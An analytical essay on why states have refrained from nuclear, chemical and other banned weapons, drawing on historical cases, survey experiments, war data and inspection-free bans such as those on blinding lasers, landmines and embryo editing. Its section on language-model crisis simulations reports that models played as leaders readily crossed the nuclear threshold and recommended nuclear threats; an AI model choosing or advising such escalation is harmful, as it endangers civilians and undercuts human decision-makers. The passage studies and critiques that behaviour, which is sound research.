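During its own war in Vietnam, the United States had plenty of warheads and targets. Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, possibly with fewer deaths than the war actually caused. He said fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Johnson's advisers did fear that escalation would bring China into the war, though the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, said a nuclear attack would expose the United States to accusations that it used such weapons only against non-whites.

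Officials were also reluctant to discuss using nuclear weapons. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the Vietnam War and called the nuclear one "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968 General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study using nuclear weapons to defend Khe Sanh, a besieged American base. Officials in Washington soon closed it down because they feared that the press would find out.

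Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, recalled describing to State Department planners in 1965 a weapon in which a nuclear explosion would merely propel metal projectiles at the enemy. The planners rejected even a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. If Cohen's account is right, they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever damage it did. But he was promoting these weapons and had reason to portray his opponents as irrational.

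Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, said in 1997 that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". He denied that world opinion was a reason for not using them. His statement supports both the utility and taboo accounts, but he made it more than two decades after the war, when he had a reputation to protect.

President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. Kimball and Burr describe a CIA report in his files that mentions advice to drop a nuclear bomb on North Vietnam. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger planned a large attack, code-named Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in any particular crisis, but Tannenwald thinks he overstated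 the denial.

### The Gulf War

Iraq's army in Kuwait in 1991 was a more suitable nuclear target because its troops were massed in a desert with few civilians. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Yet General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled telling the defence secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that".

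President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas. His government kept this secret and hinted at the opposite, so the warning that may have deterred Saddam Hussein from using gas was partly a bluff. Schelling was confident that a president who felt forced to escalate after a devastating gas attack would have chosen nuclear weapons. Bush's decision is evidence against this view, although no such attack occurred to test whether he would keep to it.

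The coalition was winning easily, which is enough to explain why it did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this but argues that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because nuclear weapons carried a stigma. From 1962, the Kennedy administration pressed for expensive conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would not have to rely on nuclear ones. But she concedes that nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union could also have produced this shift toward conventional forces.

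### Two readings of the same reasons

| Consideration | Calculation is enough | A norm is needed too |
|---|---|---|
| Stock size | In 1950 bombs were scarce and Europe came first | By 1953 they were plentiful, and leaders still felt restrained |
| Targets and training | Korea offered poor targets and troops were unprepared | Truman's reluctance had slowed the planning, and opponents of use tended to find no targets |
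| Allies and opinion | Losing support is a cost like any other | The cost arose because people thought nuclear weapons were different |
| Escalation | A war with China would outweigh any gain | Officials disagreed about the risk, so it did not settle the matter |
| Morality | Officials may claim scruples afterwards | Some complained of the moral obstacle in secret |

The evidence is strongest for a norm that restrained leaders because they feared the political consequences of breaking it. Eisenhower and Nixon did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong, but both expected political damage because other people did. These cases fit both Tannenwald's and Paul's accounts, since a leader who fears for his reputation is responding to what other people find unacceptable. There is weaker evidence that leaders' own moral beliefs restrained them, and it comes more from memoirs and late interviews.

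### Whether anything vital was at stake

Sceptics can object that none of these wars threatened the survival of the United States, which could accept a draw in Korea and defeat in Vietnam and remain a superpower. On this view, the cases show only that governments do not use extreme weapons for limited gains.

One reply is that leaders took the stakes seriously at the time. In 1950 the American army in Korea risked being driven into the sea, and later presidents repeatedly called victory in Vietnam vital. Truman had used the bomb in August 1945 even though American survival was not at risk then either. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1945 years of total war had weakened objections to bombing cities.

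Other countries provide harder cases. In 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise a nuclear attack on the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although Schelling (2005) called them "perfect targets", with no civilians nearby. Israel had more at stake than the United States ever did in Asia, but it soon recovered by conventional means, and Egypt had a nuclear-armed patron. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although Afghanistan had none.

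The objection still stands, partly because supporters of restraint themselves made an exception for survival. Rusk, who found nuclear weapons abhorrent, wrote that he might have taken part in ordering a first strike if the Soviet Union had launched a massive conventional attack on Western Europe. The World Court left a similar question open. The norm may therefore be weakest in a war that a nuclear power could not accept losing, and no such war has tested it.

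### An asset that grows with time

Schelling offers a reason why restraint might strengthen over time. In September 1964 President Johnson said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used the atom against another, and that doing so now would be a political decision "of the highest order". Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment in non-use. A leader who breaks the tradition loses the restraint that earlier leaders accumulated. In the inequality, L rises with each war in which nobody uses the weapon.

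This investment also explains why people rejected uses that looked harmless. In the 1970s American specialists dismissed a proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought even "good" nuclear explosions were bad and should continue to be seen as bad. An exception would have blurred the kind of all-or-nothing line he had described as a focal point.

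Schelling admitted that nobody knows what would happen if a country broke the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. The attack might revive the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the tradition, or a small strike might succeed and make the next one easier. Every country also benefits from the tradition, a point he doesn't develop. A government that breaks it keeps any battlefield gains, while other countries bear much of the loss.

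The long period without nuclear use is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 1 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without any would have been 44 per cent (0.99⁸¹). With a constant 3 per cent risk, it would have been 8 per cent. Schelling was unsure whether to call the result an achievement or "stunning good fortune". The change in how officials spoke, from Dulles's complaints in 1953 to Sununu's remark in 1991, is better evidence that the norm grew stronger.

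### Threats over Ukraine and the end of arms limits

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage Western support for it. In 2024 it revised its doctrine to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's backing as a joint attack by both, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). Russia has not used nuclear weapons, even though Ukraine has none and attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones in June 2025 (Kritik Bakış, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026).

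In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and its allies had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. He attributed the decision not to launch one to "the lack of a direct necessity", according to Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026). Taken literally, this explains Russia's restraint by utility rather than a taboo, but a government that wants its enemies to believe its threats has good reason to hide any moral reluctance. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev has limited direct power and that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had signed a declaration the previous week that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought.

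Formal arms control has weakened more clearly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia says it offered to keep to the warhead limit for another year and received no answer, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. The treaty limited the number of weapons, not their use, so its end does not directly weaken the practice of non-use.

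New kinds of weapons may matter more. Soha cites an NBC report from August that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin examine accurate, low-yield weapons, which might kill few civilians. Such weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders hold back because of the destruction or the civilian deaths, but not if they regard every nuclear explosion as forbidden. Tannenwald pointed out in 1999 that small, accurate weapons could undermine the objection at the core of the taboo, that nuclear weapons are disproportionate.

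Specialists disagree about how well the norm is holding. In *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, Hoekema (2026) sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons, while the title of Charli Carpenter's *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) states the opposite view. Survey researchers have found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons among the American public. But threats and public attitudes are indirect evidence, and Russia has so far kept to the tradition of non-use in Ukraine.

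### Restraint that depends on being seen

Nuclear non-use suggests that a ban on use can last for decades without inspectors, or even a treaty, if everyone would know of a breach. Much of the restraint in these cases depended on that publicity. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have held back if he could have used nuclear weapons in Vietnam as secretly as he bombed Cambodia. Paul's explanation also depends on publicity, because an act that nobody discovers does not harm a government's reputation.

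The inequality shows how much stronger a tradition would have to be to restrain a government that can act in secret. With δ = 0.9 and no moral reluctance, a government forgoes a gain of 2 if 9pL is at least 2. L must therefore be at least about 0.22 when detection is certain (p = 1), but about 11, or fifty times as large, when p is 0.02, as in the earlier hidden-laboratory example. Only leaders who think the act wrong in itself would be equally restrained in both cases, and the evidence that such leaders existed is the weakest part of the nuclear record.

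The nuclear powers also kept their weapons, so none of them had to trust a rival to disarm. Because other countries could start making nuclear weapons in secret, governments wrote a treaty and sent inspectors to prevent this, rather than relying on stigma alone.

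## What surveys and data on wars show about the strength of norms

Case studies of restraint rely on what a few dozen officials wrote down or remembered. Other researchers have studied more people and more wars. Some run survey experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different versions of an invented crisis and compare their answers. Others code how states behaved in many wars and test whether treaty members behaved better than non-members. On the whole, these studies find that norms have weaker effects than the case studies suggest.

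### Changing how well the weapon works

An ordinary poll can show how many people oppose a nuclear strike but not whether anything would change their minds. To test whether opinions would shift, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans an invented news story about an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory in Syria and asked them to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the story.

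People who find nuclear use unthinkable should reject it in every version of the survey, while people who weigh the consequences should accept it more readily as the conventional alternative gets worse. About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes were equally effective. That share rose to 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. The nuclear strike's military advantage therefore changed the choice of roughly a third of the public.

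Press and colleagues found that the 49 per cent who still preferred the conventional strike mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In the earlier inequality, this fear is part of the future loss L, not the moral reluctance s. The experiment is evidence against a widespread taboo, but it fits Schelling's idea that people value the tradition of non-use for the protection it gives them.

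### Hiroshima in Iran

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested a scenario with higher stakes, similar to those of 1945. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 (Stanford News, 2017). In the scenario, Iran attacked an American warship, Congress declared war, and the president had to choose between marching on Tehran and bombing an Iranian city to force a surrender. The invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians with conventional weapons, or either 100,000 or two million with a nuclear weapon, depending on the version (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*).

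Sixty-seven per cent of respondents preferred the conventional bombing to the invasion, and 55.6 per cent preferred the nuclear attack that killed as many people as the bombing. The difference of about 11 points measures aversion to the nuclear weapon itself. Only the attack that killed two million was less popular than the invasion.

The survey also asked whether people would support the president if he had already ordered the attack. At least 59 per cent said yes in every version, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. So some people who would have chosen the invasion were willing to back a president who chose the bomb. Support hardly varied with the weapon, and a leader worried about voters would care more about it than about which option people preferred. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports that the two researchers concluded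 public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use.

Approval of the nuclear attack also stayed at about 60 per cent when the death toll rose from 100,000 to two million. Sagan called this politically very significant in a talk at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). The result suggests that respondents did not hold a strong norm against killing civilians. But people who ignore 1.9 million additional deaths are not weighing the consequences carefully either. They may have wanted to support their president or punish Iran.

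Americans do not seem unusual in this. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found substantial support in all four for nuclear strikes that offered a military advantage. Michal Smetana and his colleagues compared reactions to nuclear, chemical and conventional strikes. Their respondents objected more to the nuclear and chemical strikes, which suggests the kind of weapon matters to people, even if military advantage can outweigh it.

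*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the Iran story and examine political identity, gender and the wish to punish. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war, because attitudes depend so much on the context and the person. If leaders differ as much as the public does, a norm could restrain one president and have little effect on the next.

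### What an invented crisis leaves out

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the standard scenarios have no real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around what Donald Trump said about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Online respondents also have only a few minutes, no advisers and no responsibility for the result. It is hard to say which way this distorts their answers. They may approve of a strike more readily because nobody will actually die, or less readily because they are calmer than they would be after a real attack on an American ship. In the wartime polls on gas, the stakes were real and a majority still opposed using it.

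Participants in the experiments also learn in advance how well each weapon will work. Real governments had to find this out, and in Korea officials' reluctance to use the bomb may have made them less likely to find good targets. An experiment that fixes the odds at 90 and 45 per cent cannot detect a norm that works in this way. Goddard and Larkin criticise the survey literature more broadly as theoretically problematic.

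The public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the people who do may be more cautious. For this reason, Smetana and Michal Onderco have compared German citizens with members of parliament. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War, in which officials and officers played out crises. He found the players more hesitant to use nuclear weapons than one would expect from the survey results.

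Foreign opinion may also matter more than opinion at home. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that more people abroad, "particularly in Western Europe", would doubt that it was just. Truman and Dulles worried about foreign reactions, which a survey of Americans does not measure.

### Counting violations in wars

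James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) uses data on twentieth-century wars between states to rate each state's conduct toward each of its enemies on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. States had one of their best records on chemical and biological weapons and their worst on civilians.

Morrow attributes much of this difference to who can commit a violation. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner against orders, and the enemy can't easily tell whether the soldier's government approved. Gas usually requires a decision by the high command, so a gas attack is clearer evidence of policy, and the enemy can respond to it. Mutual restraint is easier to maintain when individuals can't break it by accident.

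He also found that each side tended to match the other's conduct, most strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification alone was associated with better conduct by democracies, but not by other states. This suggests that a treaty makes clear to enemies which rule they share and gives courts, legislators and voters at home a standard to enforce.

The good record on gas does not prove restraint, though, because many states in these wars had no gas or no good use for it.

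In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague and Geneva conventions intentionally killed fewer enemy civilians than other states did, even among democracies or where both sides had joined. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, and wars with expansive aims.

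The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Morrow found the worst compliance on the killing of civilians, the only issue the other study covers, and a government that expects terror to bring surrender has much to gain from killing them. A treaty may affect conduct when the temptation to violate it is modest but make no measurable difference when the temptation is strong. The studies do disagree about democracies, probably in part because one rates conduct on nine issues and the other counts civilian deaths.

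### States that join because they already comply

Comparing treaty members with other states is misleading if the two groups differed before the treaty. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They judged a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that compliance with most treaties is high because the treaties are shallow, and that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states are more tempted to cheat on them.

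A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 60 of 100 states have no interest in using gas and that the other 40 would use it in half of their wars, whether or not they had joined a ban. Fifty of the first group join, as do ten of the second. If every state then fights one war, five of the 60 members use gas (8 per cent), compared with 15 of the 40 non-members (38 per cent). The non-members' rate is more than four times as high, even though the treaty had no effect on any state's behaviour.

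Following one state over time does not solve the problem. The United States renounced the first use of chemical weapons years before it ratified the Geneva Protocol, so researchers who compared its policy in the early 1960s with its policy after ratification would wrongly attribute the earlier decision to the treaty. They can adjust for observable differences, such as democracy or wealth, but they rarely have data on whether a government privately intended to use a weapon.

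Selection can also make a ban look weaker than it is. When a ban has no inspectors, a state that plans to cheat risks little by joining, as the Soviet Union's membership of the Biological Weapons Convention showed. An inspected treaty may attract fewer such states, so the gap between members and non-members would be larger even if inspectors never caught anyone.

Comparing treaty members with outsiders measures the effect of joining, not the effect of the norm. The United States was outside the Geneva Protocol in 1945, yet the stigma on gas affected its decisions. If a norm restrains members and non-members equally, a study like Valentino, Huth and Croco's will find no effect from membership.

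### A nuclear crisis played by language models

Since wars between nuclear powers are too rare to study statistically, some researchers simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

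The models played 21 games, and 95 per cent of the games reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than cities. The true share may be a little lower, because his category covers everything from a limited strike upwards, including two actions that only threaten cities, and because the simulation sometimes escalated a nuclear-level action by accident. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less severe choices.

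No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight games with a deadline. The earlier inequality predicts this kind of change because a player has no future to lose on the last turn, so δ is effectively zero and only reluctance can hold the player back. Claude's behavior is harder to explain this way because it escalated to nuclear threats with or without a deadline.

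The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Threats against cities gained their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. According to one scenario, survival required "decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but included the statement that "all options must be considered". Civilian deaths did not lower a side's score, and no parliament or ally could object.

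Other studies show how much the set-up matters. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models short crisis scenarios written by experts and asked each to recommend one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game in which launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

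| Study | Task | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns against a model | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the winning move against a defenceless enemy | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹). The incentives, and the way each side's escalation provoked the other's, probably explain much of the rest.

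Even the language a model reasons in can change the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the answer options in a different order, and all five responses agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. These models do not have a single, stable level of nuclear restraint that one simulation could measure.

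Payne's experiment shows that these three models would readily cross the nuclear threshold under rules that rewarded it, and that models that held back in one setting did not always do so in another. This matters if governments use such systems for advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. A model could still influence which options those humans see. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers to escalation questions, far more often than they recommended nuclear use.

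The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what states would do. Unlike a model writing about an invented country, a real president has to persuade officers and allies and live with the consequences. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, but also that the human record may be too short to show how strong the taboo is. His games can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because no people played them. Before using models as stand-ins for governments, researchers would have to show that models choose as experienced officials do in the same crisis. In an earlier study that Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than such officials in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

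## Other bans that were never inspected, from blinding lasers to genome editing

If Downs and his colleagues are right that most treaties require little of states, a ban without inspectors should hold only as long as few governments want what it forbids. Several smaller bans help test this. They range from weather weapons, which hardly anyone wanted, to landmines, which many armies relied on. In some cases, demand rose after the ban was in place.

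### Lasers that blind

By the late 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were developing lasers that could damage a soldier's eyes from far away. At the United Nations in 1988, Sweden proposed banning lasers as weapons against people. The proposal failed, and a legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook cited this as a sign that governments did not want to regulate such weapons.

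In October 1995 governments accepted a narrower ban, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids its parties to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They may still use lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily or to kill them. They may also use a laser that blinds people permanently if the blindness is a side effect of a lawful use, such as attacking enemy optical sights. The protocol does not ban making or storing blinding lasers, and it has no inspectors.

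Two laser weapon programmes ended without inspections. In October 1995 the Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the US Army was about to produce. The Army described it as a weapon against optical sights, so the protocol might have allowed it. The Pentagon may have cancelled it because of a campaign by human-rights groups and the Red Cross, or because it feared that cheap blinding lasers would spread to its enemies. A Chinese state company had been marketing the ZM-87, a portable laser meant to injure eyes at long range, and reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

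By 2015, no party had violated the ban on permanently blinding lasers and no state had used them in armed conflict, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Because of this record, and because the ban came before the weapon was in wide use, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* proposed it as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The 1899 ban on gas shells also came before wide use, but it failed.

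Crootof, a law professor, disagrees. She combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. The table gives her view of five of them.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Other weapons can do the job | Often, because temporary dazzlers have a similar effect | Not where a person could not survive or react in time |
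| States understand the weapon's effects | Yes, and the effects are limited | Less so, because no other weapon acts so independently |
| Armed forces do not yet depend on it | No one had used it in combat | Some systems are already in use |
| It causes needless suffering | Yes, since dazzlers are available | Not necessarily |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed line separates "fully" autonomous weapons from existing ones |

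Crootof thinks only one of the twelve conditions, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She also expects breaches to be hard to identify, because a weapon's autonomy is not visible. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a law review article from the same year, she wrote that nobody had yet defined autonomy coherently for the law of war. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could revolutionise warfare and argued that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof replied that this potential makes states less willing to give the weapons up.

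Twelve conditions are a lot to draw from a few bans, and she does not say which matter most, so some of them will fit almost any outcome. Several amount to the claim that states give up weapons they can do without. The laser protocol is good evidence for that claim, but it does little to show that a ban can restrain a government that badly wants a weapon.

The protocol also shows that a ban can hold as a focal point without good moral reasoning behind it. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" to let soldiers kill with a laser but not blind with one. An article on Just Security criticises the ban for singling out one technology, because its supporters assumed blindness could never be treated and medicine is making that less true.

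### Weather weapons and bombs in orbit

The 1977 convention on environmental modification is an even easier case because it has had little to restrain. No army knows how to steer a hurricane or start an earthquake on demand. The United States did seed clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, hoping heavier rain would make North Vietnamese supply routes impassable, but the results were uncertain. The convention forbids states to manipulate the environment as a weapon if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe, so it may not cover small-scale rainmaking. A party can complain to the Security Council, but nobody has a right to inspect.

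Nuclear weapons in orbit also seemed to have little use when the Outer Space Treaty banned them in 1967, because missiles on land were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite. The Soviet Union tested a system for sending a warhead partway round the Earth, but American officials decided that it did not break the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

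Large satellite networks have given an orbital bomb a new purpose. According to Reuters' *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite* (2026), US officials say that Russia has spent years developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy a whole network, such as the Starlink system that Ukrainian troops use. *Росія розробляє космічну ядерну зброю* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, reports that a blast as large as an American test in 1962 could make low orbits unusable for years. Russia would also lose satellites of its own, which may restrain it more than the treaty does.

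The United States first made the accusation publicly in February 2024. That July the director of its Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency had tracked Russia's intentions for "almost a decade", according to VOA's *Russia, China taking space into dangerous territory, US says*. American officials link the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. They think it tests technology for the weapon but is not a weapon itself, and by late 2024 it appeared to be tumbling out of control, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cosmic malfunction*. In its 2026 report on threats in space, the Defense Intelligence Agency again concludes that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (*Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

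On 23 November 2026 German media reported, citing unnamed Western sources, that the satellite is called Sputnik-S and has stood fully built near Moscow for several years. Intelligence analysts had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026) notes in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the reports do not give the exact wording of the original warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how confident the analysts were. The Kremlin's spokesman said such anonymous claims were hardly worth taking seriously. As of 1 December there was no confirmed decision to launch and no date, according to UNN's *Russia may deploy nuclear weapons in space* (2026).

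Even if the reports are entirely true, Russia has not yet broken the treaty. Putting the satellite into orbit would breach it, as IBTimes UK's *NATO Pledges To Defend Space* notes, but building it and storing it on the ground would not. Western governments could watch the launch but could not easily prove what was on board.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a way to check a satellite for a nuclear warhead without Russia's consent. Between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres up, fast protons from the radiation belts strike satellites. When they hit a heavy metal such as the uranium in a warhead, they release a burst of neutrons that an ordinary satellite would not produce. The researchers calculate that a small inspection satellite 4 kilometres away could identify a warhead with more than 99 per cent probability in about a week, 24 Kanal reports. Ten such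 satellites would need about 15 hours. The method would work less well at heights with fewer protons. It may also be too slow, since the German reports say Sputnik-S would be ready for use soon after launch.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or steps on them. Members report each year on their stocks and minefields. They can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but there are no routine inspections. A state that wants to leave must give six months' notice.

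Five European states have now left the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Associated Press' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* quotes Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, as saying Poland must "use all means to deter Russia". Poland destroyed the last of its stock in 2016 and now plans to make its own mines. It says it will store them and lay them only if there is a realistic threat of attack. Finland plans to acquire a million mines, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* by Overton (2026), who works for a group that campaigns against armed violence.

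The war in Ukraine had changed how useful these governments thought mines were. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, said that Ukraine had delayed the Russian advance in 2022 by laying almost three million antipersonnel mines (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). She was arguing for withdrawal and may have exaggerated. If she was right, Ukraine broke the treaty on a large scale while fully bound by it, and Poland took the breach as evidence that mines are useful for defence.

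Withdrawing openly differs from cheating because it warns other states and leaves the rule intact for those that stay. A state that cheats wants to keep benefiting from a rival's restraint, as the Soviet Union could with germ weapons. Poland had no such benefit to protect, because the treaty had never restrained Russia, so L in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Poland also had nothing to gain from secrecy, since a minefield deters only invaders who know about it. The open withdrawals therefore do not prove that these governments would have refused to cheat, though they do show that the stigma against mines was too weak to restrain states that felt threatened.

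The mine ban was fragile by Crootof's own conditions, because armies had used mines for decades and thought them effective. The stigma had still looked strong, since 122 countries signed the treaty in its first two days (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026) and Crootof herself counted mines in 2015 among the weapons that bans had successfully stigmatised.

Ukraine's position is less clear. It says it has "suspended" the treaty for the rest of the war, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty allows no suspension. Withdrawing would not free Ukraine during the war either, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. The negotiators were trying to keep governments from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines. Ukraine announced its suspension rather than cheating in secret, but it has no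 recognised right to suspend.

### Cloning and editing human embryos

Bans on research should be the hardest to keep without inspection, because a few people in one laboratory can break them. Two such bans cover reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing. Reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of a human embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children.

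Governments began to ban human cloning after British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In 2001 Britain made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it. A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but gave no proof, and nobody has demonstrated a case since.

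The danger and the lack of demand may explain much of this. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk so many failed pregnancies for a patient. Most people who want a child don't want a copy of themselves.

Some families have a stronger reason to want genome editing, because it might spare their children a serious disease. According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), 70 countries forbid it by law, and most scientists have considered it too dangerous. The editing tool CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and in human embryos it has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes.

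In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. Scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

He Jiankui's case shows how little the scientific norm could do to detect a breach. Several American scientists knew of his plans, but none made them public. The world learned of the twins only because a journalist found records of the trial and He Jiankui then announced the births himself. He wanted scientific credit, which he could not get for a secret experiment. The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would rely partly on whistleblowers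 to enforce its research ban, which requires people who know of a breach to be willing to come forward.

A scientist or clinic with a paying client might not want publicity, so the lack of other known cases is weak evidence that none exist. If outsiders had a one in five chance of discovering each secret birth, four such births would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of all going undiscovered.

Demand for editing has also been limited. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one without the mutation, so a doctor who edited an embryo would usually take a large risk for a small benefit. It is hard to say how much the norm itself discouraged editing, because the scientists who opposed editing gave safety as one of their main reasons.

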